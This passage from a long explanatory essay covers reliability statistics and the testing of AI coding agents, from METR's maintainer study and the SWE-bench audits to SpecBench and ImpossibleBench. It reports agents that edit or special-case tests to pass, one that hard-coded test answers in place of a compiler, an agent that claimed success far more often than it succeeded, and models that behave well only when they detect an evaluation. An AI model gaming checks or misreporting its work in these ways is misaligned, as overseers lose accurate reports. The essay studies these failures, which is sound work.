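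Conservative assumptions can also require many more tests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) compare the two approaches for the claim that a program will handle its next 46 demands with about 99% probability. Under a uniform prior, supporting this claim takes 4,602 failure-free demands. If the assessor keeps only how much probability that prior puts in each of three ranges, the worst case takes between about 39,000 and 47,000.

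An observed failure is even more damaging. In the simplest case above, one failure reduces the guarantee to zero, because it shows the program has a fault and the assessor has made no claim about how often a faulty program might fail. To regain a guarantee, the assessor needs separate evidence that even a faulty version would rarely fail.

The weak point is *f*, which here has to be the probability of no failures in real use, not just of no faults in the code. The yen developers might sincerely have put it at 0.9, although every yen refund was going to be wrong. Salako and Muhammad concede that such prior statements strongly influence the result for ultra-high targets, and that people still have to work out when the statements are justified.

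### When the arithmetic applies

The bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. Suppose yen refunds will make up 1% of next month's traffic. A random sample of 3,000 requests from that month would include about 30 yen refunds and would almost certainly expose the error, provided somebody checked the bank statements. But the company can only sample from the past, when it had no customers in Japan. It could pass 3,000 tests, claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and then get 1 refund in 100 wrong. It would help to test yen refunds separately, since 300 processed without error through the bank's trial system would support a failure probability below 1% for yen.

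The tests can just as easily fail to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 30 small variations on each of 100 situations, and all the variations of a situation pass or fail together, the company effectively has 100 independent tests and a bound of 3%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) concludes that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

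Tests of language models often have this structure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 generations per model, all from the same 90 prompts. This is a good deal of evidence about how a model varies on those prompts, but for a claim about new prompts, the effective sample could be as small as 90.

The formula also counts only the failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle catches half of them, the company needs twice as many clean tests for the same bound, and if it accepts every wrong yen refund, no number of clean tests is enough. An agent's own report of success is a particularly poor oracle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a model that submitted work as finished in 100% of its trials, while an external check found that it had solved the task in 44%. Even an accurate oracle needs a definition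 of failure. The prompt study computes its failure rates under three definitions. The first counts only harmful answers, the second also counts failures to refuse, and the third adds gibberish.

Finally, the evidence applies only to one version in one environment, and any change to the code makes it a new program. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and David Wright showing that, after a repair, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start counting again, as many people would. Under the uniform prior, keeping the failure raises the total for the 46-demand claim from 4,602 to 9,229.

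### Why a regression suite is not such a sample

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers rerun after each change to check that old functions still work. If the payment company runs 3,000 such tests every night, it collects over a million passes a year. Those passes don't justify using the rule of three to claim a failure probability below 3 in a million, because they come from repeating the same 3,000 tests.

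The calculation fails because a deterministic test gives the same result every night on unchanged code, so a year of runs contains at most 3,000 distinct observations. Developers also wrote those tests for cases they thought of, boundaries such as a refund of zero, and bugs customers had already reported, rather than sampling them from real use.

The least visible problem is selection. A coding agent that sees a failed test edits the program and tries again until the suite passes. If the agent is persistent enough, the suite will eventually pass whether the program fails once in a million refunds or once in ten, so a pass can't be used to distinguish the two failure rates. In practice some of the repairs remove real faults, so the program probably improves, but passing the suite doesn't measure the improvement.

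Designed tests are still often better than random tests for finding faults. A developer who suspects trouble at a refund of zero can test it directly, while random sampling might not produce one for years. Estimating how often the remaining faults will matter requires random tests drawn from real use.

To estimate reliability, the company would freeze a version, draw requests that neither the developers nor the agent had seen, and judge the results once. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, follows this pattern. It uses one set of cases to choose a threshold for when a system may act without human review, fixes that threshold, and then measures success on 375 held-out cases. It reports an exact 95% lower bound on the success rate for the cases the system handles alone. Even if a system handled all 375 cases without a mistake, its failure probability could still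 be 0.8%. If the developers used those 375 results to improve the system, they would need fresh cases for the next estimate.

### Agents that must succeed every time

An AI agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next, so researchers run each task several times. They then summarise the runs in two quite different ways. If the agent succeeds with probability *q* on each independent run, then

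- pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds;
- pass^*k* = *q*^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed.

For *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 8, pass@*k* is above 99.99% and pass^*k* is 43%. Jarmak advises choosing the measure whose definition of failure is closest to what counts as failure in the deployment. Pass@*k* suits a developer who asks for eight drafts and can recognise a good one. The payment company needs pass^*k* because every refund it sends must be correct.

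The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. One agent may succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Averaged over the tasks, pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The second is also easier to deploy, because the company can find out which tasks not to give it.

Small trials make pass^*k* look better than the evidence warrants. If an agent succeeds in ten runs out of ten, its estimated pass^8 is 100%, but those runs cannot rule out a failure probability of 26%, at which pass^8 would be 9%. To support a 95% chance that 1,000 consecutive refunds all go right, the company would have to rule out failure probabilities above about 1 in 19,500. That would take about 58,000 clean tests.

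### Bounds for AI models, and models that recognise a test

Safety researchers use the same mathematics to assess whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring computing resources for itself. In these tests, success is the worrying outcome. Because complete successes are rare, evaluators often divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one and record whether it reaches that milestone.

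*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what evaluators can conclude from a test record with no successes when the deployed agent can try many times. In an example with four milestones, the agent fails all ten test attempts at each. The evaluators want to claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for up to 169 deployment attempts. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the record supports the claim for only ten, because the agent then needs to succeed just once at each milestone. Evaluators therefore need to know how the deployment handles partial progress before they can interpret the test results.

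The calculation also requires that the agent be no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it. The usual condition that tests resemble use is harder to satisfy here because a deployed agent may have memory, helpful users or better tools.

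A model that can detect when it is being tested can break this assumption. Suppose it behaves well whenever a request looks like part of an evaluation. Then *n* clean tests bound its failure probability only in evaluations, not in use, even if *n* rises from 3,000 to 3 million. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves the corresponding result for an attacker who stays dormant until a system is certified: no finite assessment can rule out different behaviour after it ends. Car makers similarly used software that cleaned up the exhaust only during emissions tests.

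Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise, for example by replaying real requests, but they still need evidence that the model cannot tell tests from real use. Alternatively, checks can continue after deployment. Each evening, the accountant compares the payment service's records with the bank's. These records come from real use, so recognising a test no longer helps the model, but some customers may have received the wrong amount by the time she finds an error.

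## Experiments: test-passing code put before stricter judges

The bounds from a clean test run cover only the failures that the oracle detects. Researchers can find what an oracle misses by giving code that has passed its tests to a stricter judge. In 2025 and 2026, several teams did this with AI-written code. Their judges were open-source maintainers, programs that generate random input, and simulated attacks.

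### METR's study of merge decisions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human developer has already resolved. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Its change must then pass tests it has not seen, which check the fix and whether older functions still work. In a real project, the change would also need approval from a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, before being merged into the main version.

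In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two verdicts. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes, covering 95 issues, written by five AI models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 changes that had passed the hidden tests, and the other 31 appear to be failed changes included as a check. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, though it admits they could sometimes have guessed.

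Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also checked how these four would treat changes known to be acceptable. It gave them 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%.

METR therefore treats 68% as full marks and divides each model's merge rate by it. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human-written change passes the tests.

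On average, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of their attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. On the adjusted figures, the maintainers refused a little over 40% of the changes that passed, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

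The least certain number here is the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for good human changes, because it rests on only 47 changes. Sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes and accepted them for that reason, which would make the adjusted gap too large. But the gap would disappear only if the true acceptance rate were about 39%, which is hard to believe.

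The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

### What the reviewers objected to

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal: the change did not do what the issue asked, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. METR charts the share of each reason and describes how the shares shifted between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without resolving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them with poor quality as their only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

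A smaller study that METR published in August 2025 gives more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that human developers had written. METR's own staff then read 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests:

- All four lacked adequate tests of their own.
- Three had missing or incorrect documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults.
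- Two had other problems of quality, such as brittle or verbose code.
- One did not correctly implement the core of the task.

METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to repair each of these four changes. The original developers had spent 1.3 hours on the average task, so the agent might still have saved them time. Four changes are too few to support a percentage, but most of their faults were ones that no test of behaviour could detect. The one fault all four shared was missing tests, which METR told the maintainers to ignore in the larger study.

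### How far the result applies to newer models

METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. It therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without CI, because it would not run on such old versions of the code, and relied solely on METR's statement that the changes had passed tests.

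The newest model dates from September 2025. METR took the agents' changes from runs that Epoch AI, another research group, did before a major upgrade of its set-up in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the upgrade significantly improved the models' performance.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak, which seems right.

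Agents have since shown signs of becoming more useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. METR (2026) thinks developers are probably faster with AI than they were then, but calls its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change because of how participants and tasks entered the sample.

Nobody seems to have repeated the maintainer study with models from 2026. The closest work is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 maintainers designed 150 tasks for their own projects and wrote down what a change must satisfy before they would merge it. A change that misses any essential criterion scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted score. In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set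 and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

These scores mix correct behaviour with quality, so they can't be used to calculate a gap like METR's. The maintainers wrote criteria in advance instead of reading each change, and an AI model applied some of those criteria. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject. The benchmark does suggest, though, that models from the first half of 2026 still often fell short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks.

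### Unfit, or not to the maintainer's taste

One of Lu and colleagues' examples shows that a refusal can have little to do with users. The task was to send every warning in a program through one new function. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. The user would see the same text as with the maintainer's preferred version. The criteria still block the change, because any later alteration to the function would affect only the first line of these warnings.

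That is a sensible reason to refuse a merge, but not to withhold this week's release. A maintainer decides whether the project should maintain the code for years, while a deployment decision covers the use of one version under stated conditions. If a developer at the payment company copies the refund limit into three files, customers will get the right refunds until somebody changes the limit in only two of them.

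METR's data allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is of this milder kind. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable. When METR counted any rating above 80% as a success, the raw gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of it came from changes that the maintainers refused but considered nearly ready. They thought the rest needed more work, though either bad structure or wrong behaviour could be the reason. The human baseline is also a reason for caution, because the maintainers refused about 15 of 47 changes that their own projects had accepted.

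A merge depends on people as well as code. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied agent-written changes submitted to GitHub projects and found that reviewers' engagement correlated most strongly with the outcome.

When code is refused because it doesn't resolve the issue or breaks something else, the refusal is direct evidence of a fault that the tests missed. A refusal over quality is evidence about how difficult and risky the code will be to change later. METR's result therefore doesn't show that half of test-passing code is unfit for use.

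### Tests that reject correct code

Stricter judges have also found the opposite error, in which tests reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the problems.

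In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read type annotations. Its tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the task, so a working solution that used any other name failed before the tests checked its behavior.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the task described. In one case, a developer had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function with a single change. The benchmark described only one of the faults to the agent but tested for all three.

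The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

This also matters for METR's result, which assumes that the maintainers would have refused every change that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such changes and found a wrongly rejected one on only 1 of 27 issues, but it had not picked the changes at random. If the tests rejected good changes more often than that, the true gap would be smaller.

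Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. On one task, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 included it after recalling, in its written reasoning, which release of the real project had introduced it. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions or wording from memory, so a pass could partly reflect what the model had seen in training.

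OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. It published the results in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Many of these tests were also too strict, but the engineers identified weak coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, where an incomplete fix could pass. The agents' review found this in only 4.1%. The same suite can therefore reject correct code on one task and accept unfinished code on another. In ordinary development, wrongful rejections are easier to find because a failed test stops the work and someone looks into it, while people seldom investigate a pass.

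### Ten Linux utilities, rewritten from their manuals

So far, agents have mostly scored lower under the stricter judge. But Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, found that agents did better than people by one measure. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents rewrite ten standard Linux command-line programs in C, including the search tool grep and the build tool make. The agents worked from the published manuals and were not allowed to read or run the originals.

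The stricter test was fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or deliberately distorted input and records whether it crashes or hangs. The researchers used two kinds of fuzzer on the finished AI versions and the latest human-written ones. After tracing every failure to its cause, they counted 19 distinct failures in the human-written programs (15 crashes and 4 hangs) and 5 in the AI-written ones (2 crashes and 3 hangs). The AI version failed less often for five of the programs and equally often for the other five. Both crashes in the AI versions came from older libraries that the human-written versions also used.

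This is good evidence against the idea that AI-written code is always more fragile. But a fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs, and a program can avoid some crashes by doing less. The human-written version of dash, a command interpreter, crashes on one odd combination of commands. The AI version doesn't support that combination and reports a syntax error. The AI version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, avoids another crash because it handles only plain English characters at its prompt. It silently discards the rest, including accented letters in file names.

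The agents' own tests were a much worse guide. Their version of make passed all of these tests and more than 20 rounds of auditing by other agents, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to use it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. Repairs took about another week. The agents' version of less, a program for reading text files, passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests even though eleven of its documented options did nothing.

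Shafique and colleagues stress that the results depended on careful prompts and human supervision. Their agents followed written rules for secure programming, and separate agents audited each program for security, stopping when they found no serious problem or after 20 rounds. Few coding agents work under such supervision.

### Working code and secure code

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less help. They took 150 real security flaws from existing software, removed the code around each one and asked agents to rewrite it. They set three tasks per flaw, asking the agent to rewrite a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. The instructions explained what the code should do but never mentioned security.

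The researchers then ran the same code against two hidden sets of tests. One checked the requested functions, and the other attacked the running program. Before accepting a task, the researchers confirmed that the flawed original and its repaired version both passed the functional tests, which therefore could not detect the flaw, and that only the repaired version survived the attack.

In one task, for example, a service runs a system command to attach a disk. Code that pastes the user's text straight into the command works for every ordinary disk name, but an attacker can add a second command after the name and the service will run that too.

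The six agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but it passed both the functional and security tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined pass rate, yet it still wrote insecure or broken code on about three-quarters of the tasks. The specifications the agents worked from contained nothing about security.

That rate doesn't carry over to ordinary programming, because every task contains a known trap and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult ones. The study also has no human comparison. Comparing the models with the original developers would be unfair to the developers, because the flaws come from code they had already let through, so their first versions would score zero. Wu's team includes members of Alibaba's Qwen group, and a Qwen model helped to write the tests and was one of the six models tested, but it ranked in the middle.

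A broader study suggests that newer models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) collected 380,800 short programs from 32 models and judged whether each one worked and whether it was secure. In all seven model families, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. No family closed the gap between working code and secure code, and some of the newest proprietary models made memory and arithmetic errors that earlier versions had avoided. A company that upgrades its coding agent would therefore have to repeat its security checks.

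These results may differ from those for the Linux utilities because the agents worked differently. Shafique's agents had security rules and repeated audits, while Wu's had one attempt and a specification that left security out. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and a program that withstands random input may still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

### From disagreement to harm

All of these experiments measure how often two judges disagree about the same code. This is useful before a deployment because it shows that passing the tests leaves questions open, and the reasons for the disagreement often point to what somebody should check. But the rate of disagreement doesn't measure the rate of harm, which depends on how often real use triggers a fault and how much damage follows, and none of the experiments sampled real use.

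The fuzzing results show that failures can differ greatly in how much they matter to users. The human-written dash crashes when one unusual input redirection is nested inside another, which hardly anybody would type by accident. The AI-written version of ptx, which builds indexes of words, took about ten minutes to process a 100 MB file that the human-written version finished in 15 seconds. Somebody who indexes large texts for a living would notice the delay every day, yet counting failures gives the slowdown no more weight than the crash. The harm also depends on where the program runs, since a security flaw that is harmless for years on a machine no attacker can reach can be disastrous on one open to the internet.

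## Experiments: tests written by the builder and tests written independently

The agents that rewrote make and less passed almost all of their own tests, and both programs still had serious faults. The yen refund passed its test too. In each case the builder, meaning whoever wrote the program, had also written the checks. Sion and April distinguish three ways in which such checks can mislead:

- The builder works towards passing the tests instead of meeting the specification.
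- The builder misreads the specification and puts the same misreading into the code and the tests.
- The builder's code is correct, but its tests cover only part of what the code does, so a later change can break the rest without any test failing.

### Code written to pass the tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far code that passes its tests can fall short of the specification. Its 30 programming tasks range from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The coding agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, each checking one feature. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test can require all three in one query. The specification already requires these combinations,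 and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

They measured the gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on the method for choosing which drafts to develop further. Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though the fit is loose (R² = 0.21).

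In the most extreme case, an agent asked for a C compiler produced a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program discarded the real compiler because the fake one had a higher visible score.

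Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores "reward hacking", which seems too broad. They found few deliberate exploits among the programs they inspected. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature with no shared record of tables and columns. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The hidden tests are also harder, so a weak programmer who never looked at a test score would have a gap too. Nor does a small gap show that a program works, since a program that does nothing fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero.

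One of their own experiments supports this objection. They added combination tests to the visible set, which should have narrowed the gap if agents were merely neglecting whatever nobody tested. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database, but it grew by 25 points for the compiler and barely changed on several tasks, so some of the combinations were probably just difficult.

An earlier study, included as an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper, gives better evidence of the effect of optimisation. Agents tried to speed up small routines for graphics processors. They could see how fast each routine ran by itself. The researchers also measured how fast a whole model trained with the routine, but hid this result from the agents. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds of editing to 57.8 after 100.

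In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. If the correct answer was 2, for example, an altered test might require 3. They told agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent single-function problems. Some agents edited the tests anyway, and others wrote code that gave the tested case special treatment. These were 2025 models, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the effect of the working conditions was large:

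- On single-function problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest.
- On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. An explicit option to stop and call for a human reduced it to 9%, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero for the models tested, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

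Tests and tasks also disagree by accident, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

In both experiments, someone other than the agent supplied the tests. Independently written tests therefore don't solve this problem if the agent can see them and keep trying.

### One misreading in both the code and the tests

Writing a test and writing the program both require working out the right answer from the specification. It therefore matters whether two people or agents working separately from the same specification make the same mistakes.

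In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters hoped that the versions would fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million random inputs alongside a thoroughly tested reference version.

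Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were understandable. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. One explanation they consider is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people make similar mistakes there.

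Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to one small program and do not claim that N-version programming never works. Some of its supporters attacked the result anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that these critics misdescribed their work.

Coding agents also make shared mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five agent systems, in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common error was calculating the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. Programs from several agent systems, in all three languages, made this error.

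Majority voting among three programs still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this gain probably came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result across 224 problems and twelve models. Using different models helped, but their programs still failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

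Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same idea to a builder and a verifier, the person or agent who checks the builder's work. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the builder makes an error in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the verifier misses it. If chance alone decides each outcome once *x* is fixed, an error gets past both with probability

E[*b*(*X*)*t*(*X*)] = E[*b*(*X*)] E[*t*(*X*)] + Cov(*b*(*X*), *t*(*X*)),

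where E is the average over the situations that occur in use. The covariance is positive if the builder and the verifier tend to do badly in the same situations.

Suppose 2% of refund requests are hard. The builder's code gets half of these wrong and all other requests right, so 1% of refunds are wrong. The verifier misses 90% of errors in hard requests and would miss 10% of errors elsewhere, an average of 11.6% across all requests. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 1 refund in 860 is both wrong and undetected. The true figure is 2% × 50% × 90%, or about 1 in 110.

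Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often a verifier misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone else planted. In the refund example, these rates are 90% and 11.6%.

### Planted faults and mutation testing

A seeded fault is an error that researchers deliberately put into a correct program. They run the tests and see whether any fail. Because they know where the faults are, they can count how many a test suite misses, which is rarely possible with natural faults.

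Mutation testing automates this. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. In the payment service, it might change the refund rule from "at most the original payment" to "less than the original payment". A test that refunds a payment in full would fail on that mutant and so "kill" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, excluding those whose changes don't affect behaviour. It is more informative than coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, because a test can run a line of code without checking the result.

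However, mutation testing cannot reveal a misreading shared by the code and the tests. The yen test wrongly requires the program to send the bank 500000. A mutant that omits the conversion into hundredths would send the correct value, 5000, but the test would kill it and the mutation score would rise.

### A fresh reader of the specification

Sion and April's study, published in October 2026, compared a builder's tests with those of a separate verifier. They used three small services: one for documents and payments, which they wrote themselves, and two for room booking and equipment loans, which AI models outside the comparison wrote. Each had a specification with ten requirements, and together they had 46 seeded faults, all of which the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught. Sion and April registered their two main hypotheses in advance and ran each service five times, as follows:

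1. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and a few visible tests. It wrote the program and its own tests, with up to five rounds of corrections.
2. A verifier began in a fresh context, with no access to the builder's conversation or tests. It wrote its first tests from the specification alone.
3. The verifier then read the code and added more tests, some of them aimed at mutants that its earlier tests had not killed.
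4. When one of these tests failed, the builder received a description of the failure, but not the test itself.

In one version the verifier was also Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in another it was GPT-5.5. The table gives the share of seeded faults that each set of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
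| Fresh verifier, same model | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Fresh verifier, other provider | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

In a fault-by-fault comparison, the same-model verifier's tests did better than the builder's on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34 (p = 0.006). On the two services that Sion and April had not written, the builder's and verifier's results differed on seven faults, all in room booking.

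One of the documents-and-payments faults concerned retries. A customer's device can attach a key to a payment request so that repeating the request doesn't cause a second payment. The specification required this key to be tied to the user, and the builder's code did this correctly. The seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again and retried could pay twice. In ten attempts to detect this fault or a similar one, the builder's tests never succeeded, while the verifier's tests succeeded in six.

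This is good evidence that the extra tests found something, but it is less clear why they did. The full verifier used about 126,000 additional tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per run and received feedback from mutation testing. The study did not include a builder that kept its original context and spent the same extra effort on testing, so some of the improvement may come from more work instead of a fresh start.

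Tests written by GPT-5.5, the verifier from the other provider, did no better on average than the builder's. The same-model verifier did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so they cannot separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in skill.

### Correct programs that the gate blocked

In each of the 15 runs, the builder's final program passed both the visible and the hidden tests, so the measured evaluation gap was zero. In a pilot with 20 short tasks, the only failure came from a hidden test that went beyond the specification.

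This does not contradict the large gaps in SpecBench. Sion and April's services were small, their specifications were precise, and their builder was a newer model. Any of these could explain the difference, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. Fifteen successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of 18% at 95% confidence, even if all the runs were independent, and five runs of the same service are not.

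The builder made no errors in its final programs, so the study could not show whether a verifier that uses the same model shares the builder's misreadings. It measured how often the verifier missed planted faults, which is only one of the two rates in Ghanem's comparison.

Sion and April also tried using the tests as an automatic release gate, which blocks a program if any test fails. With all the tests from the same-model verifier, the gate blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. With only the builder's tests, it blocked none.

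Most of the failing tests were valid, but the harness could not run them. They were written to run several times with different inputs, and the harness called them with no inputs, so they failed on every program. This problem accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had first counted as invalid. In one run the builder correctly identified the problem and left its code unchanged.

Once the harness ran these tests properly, wrongful blocks fell from 42 to 20 across all four versions of the verifier, two of which used only one of the testing steps. The full same-model verifier still blocked correct programs in 8 of 15 runs, although under 1% of its tests were genuinely wrong. When a gate requires every test to pass, a single wrong test can block a correct program. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one.

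The experiment could not measure the gate's recall, the share of faulty programs it would block, because no faulty program reached it. The results therefore show only the gate's drawbacks when the program is correct.

### Technical, managerial and incentive independence

Standards for critical software have long required independent checks. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence from the developers: technical, managerial and financial. Sion and April adapt these to AI agents and replace financial independence with independence of incentives.

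| Kind of independence | What it requires of an AI verifier | Evidence from their study |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | It does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may use a different model | A fresh verifier detected more faults; the one change of provider did not help |
| Managerial | The process that runs the builder cannot start, configure or stop it | Not tested separately |
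| Incentive | Its objective does not depend on the builder's success | Not tested separately |

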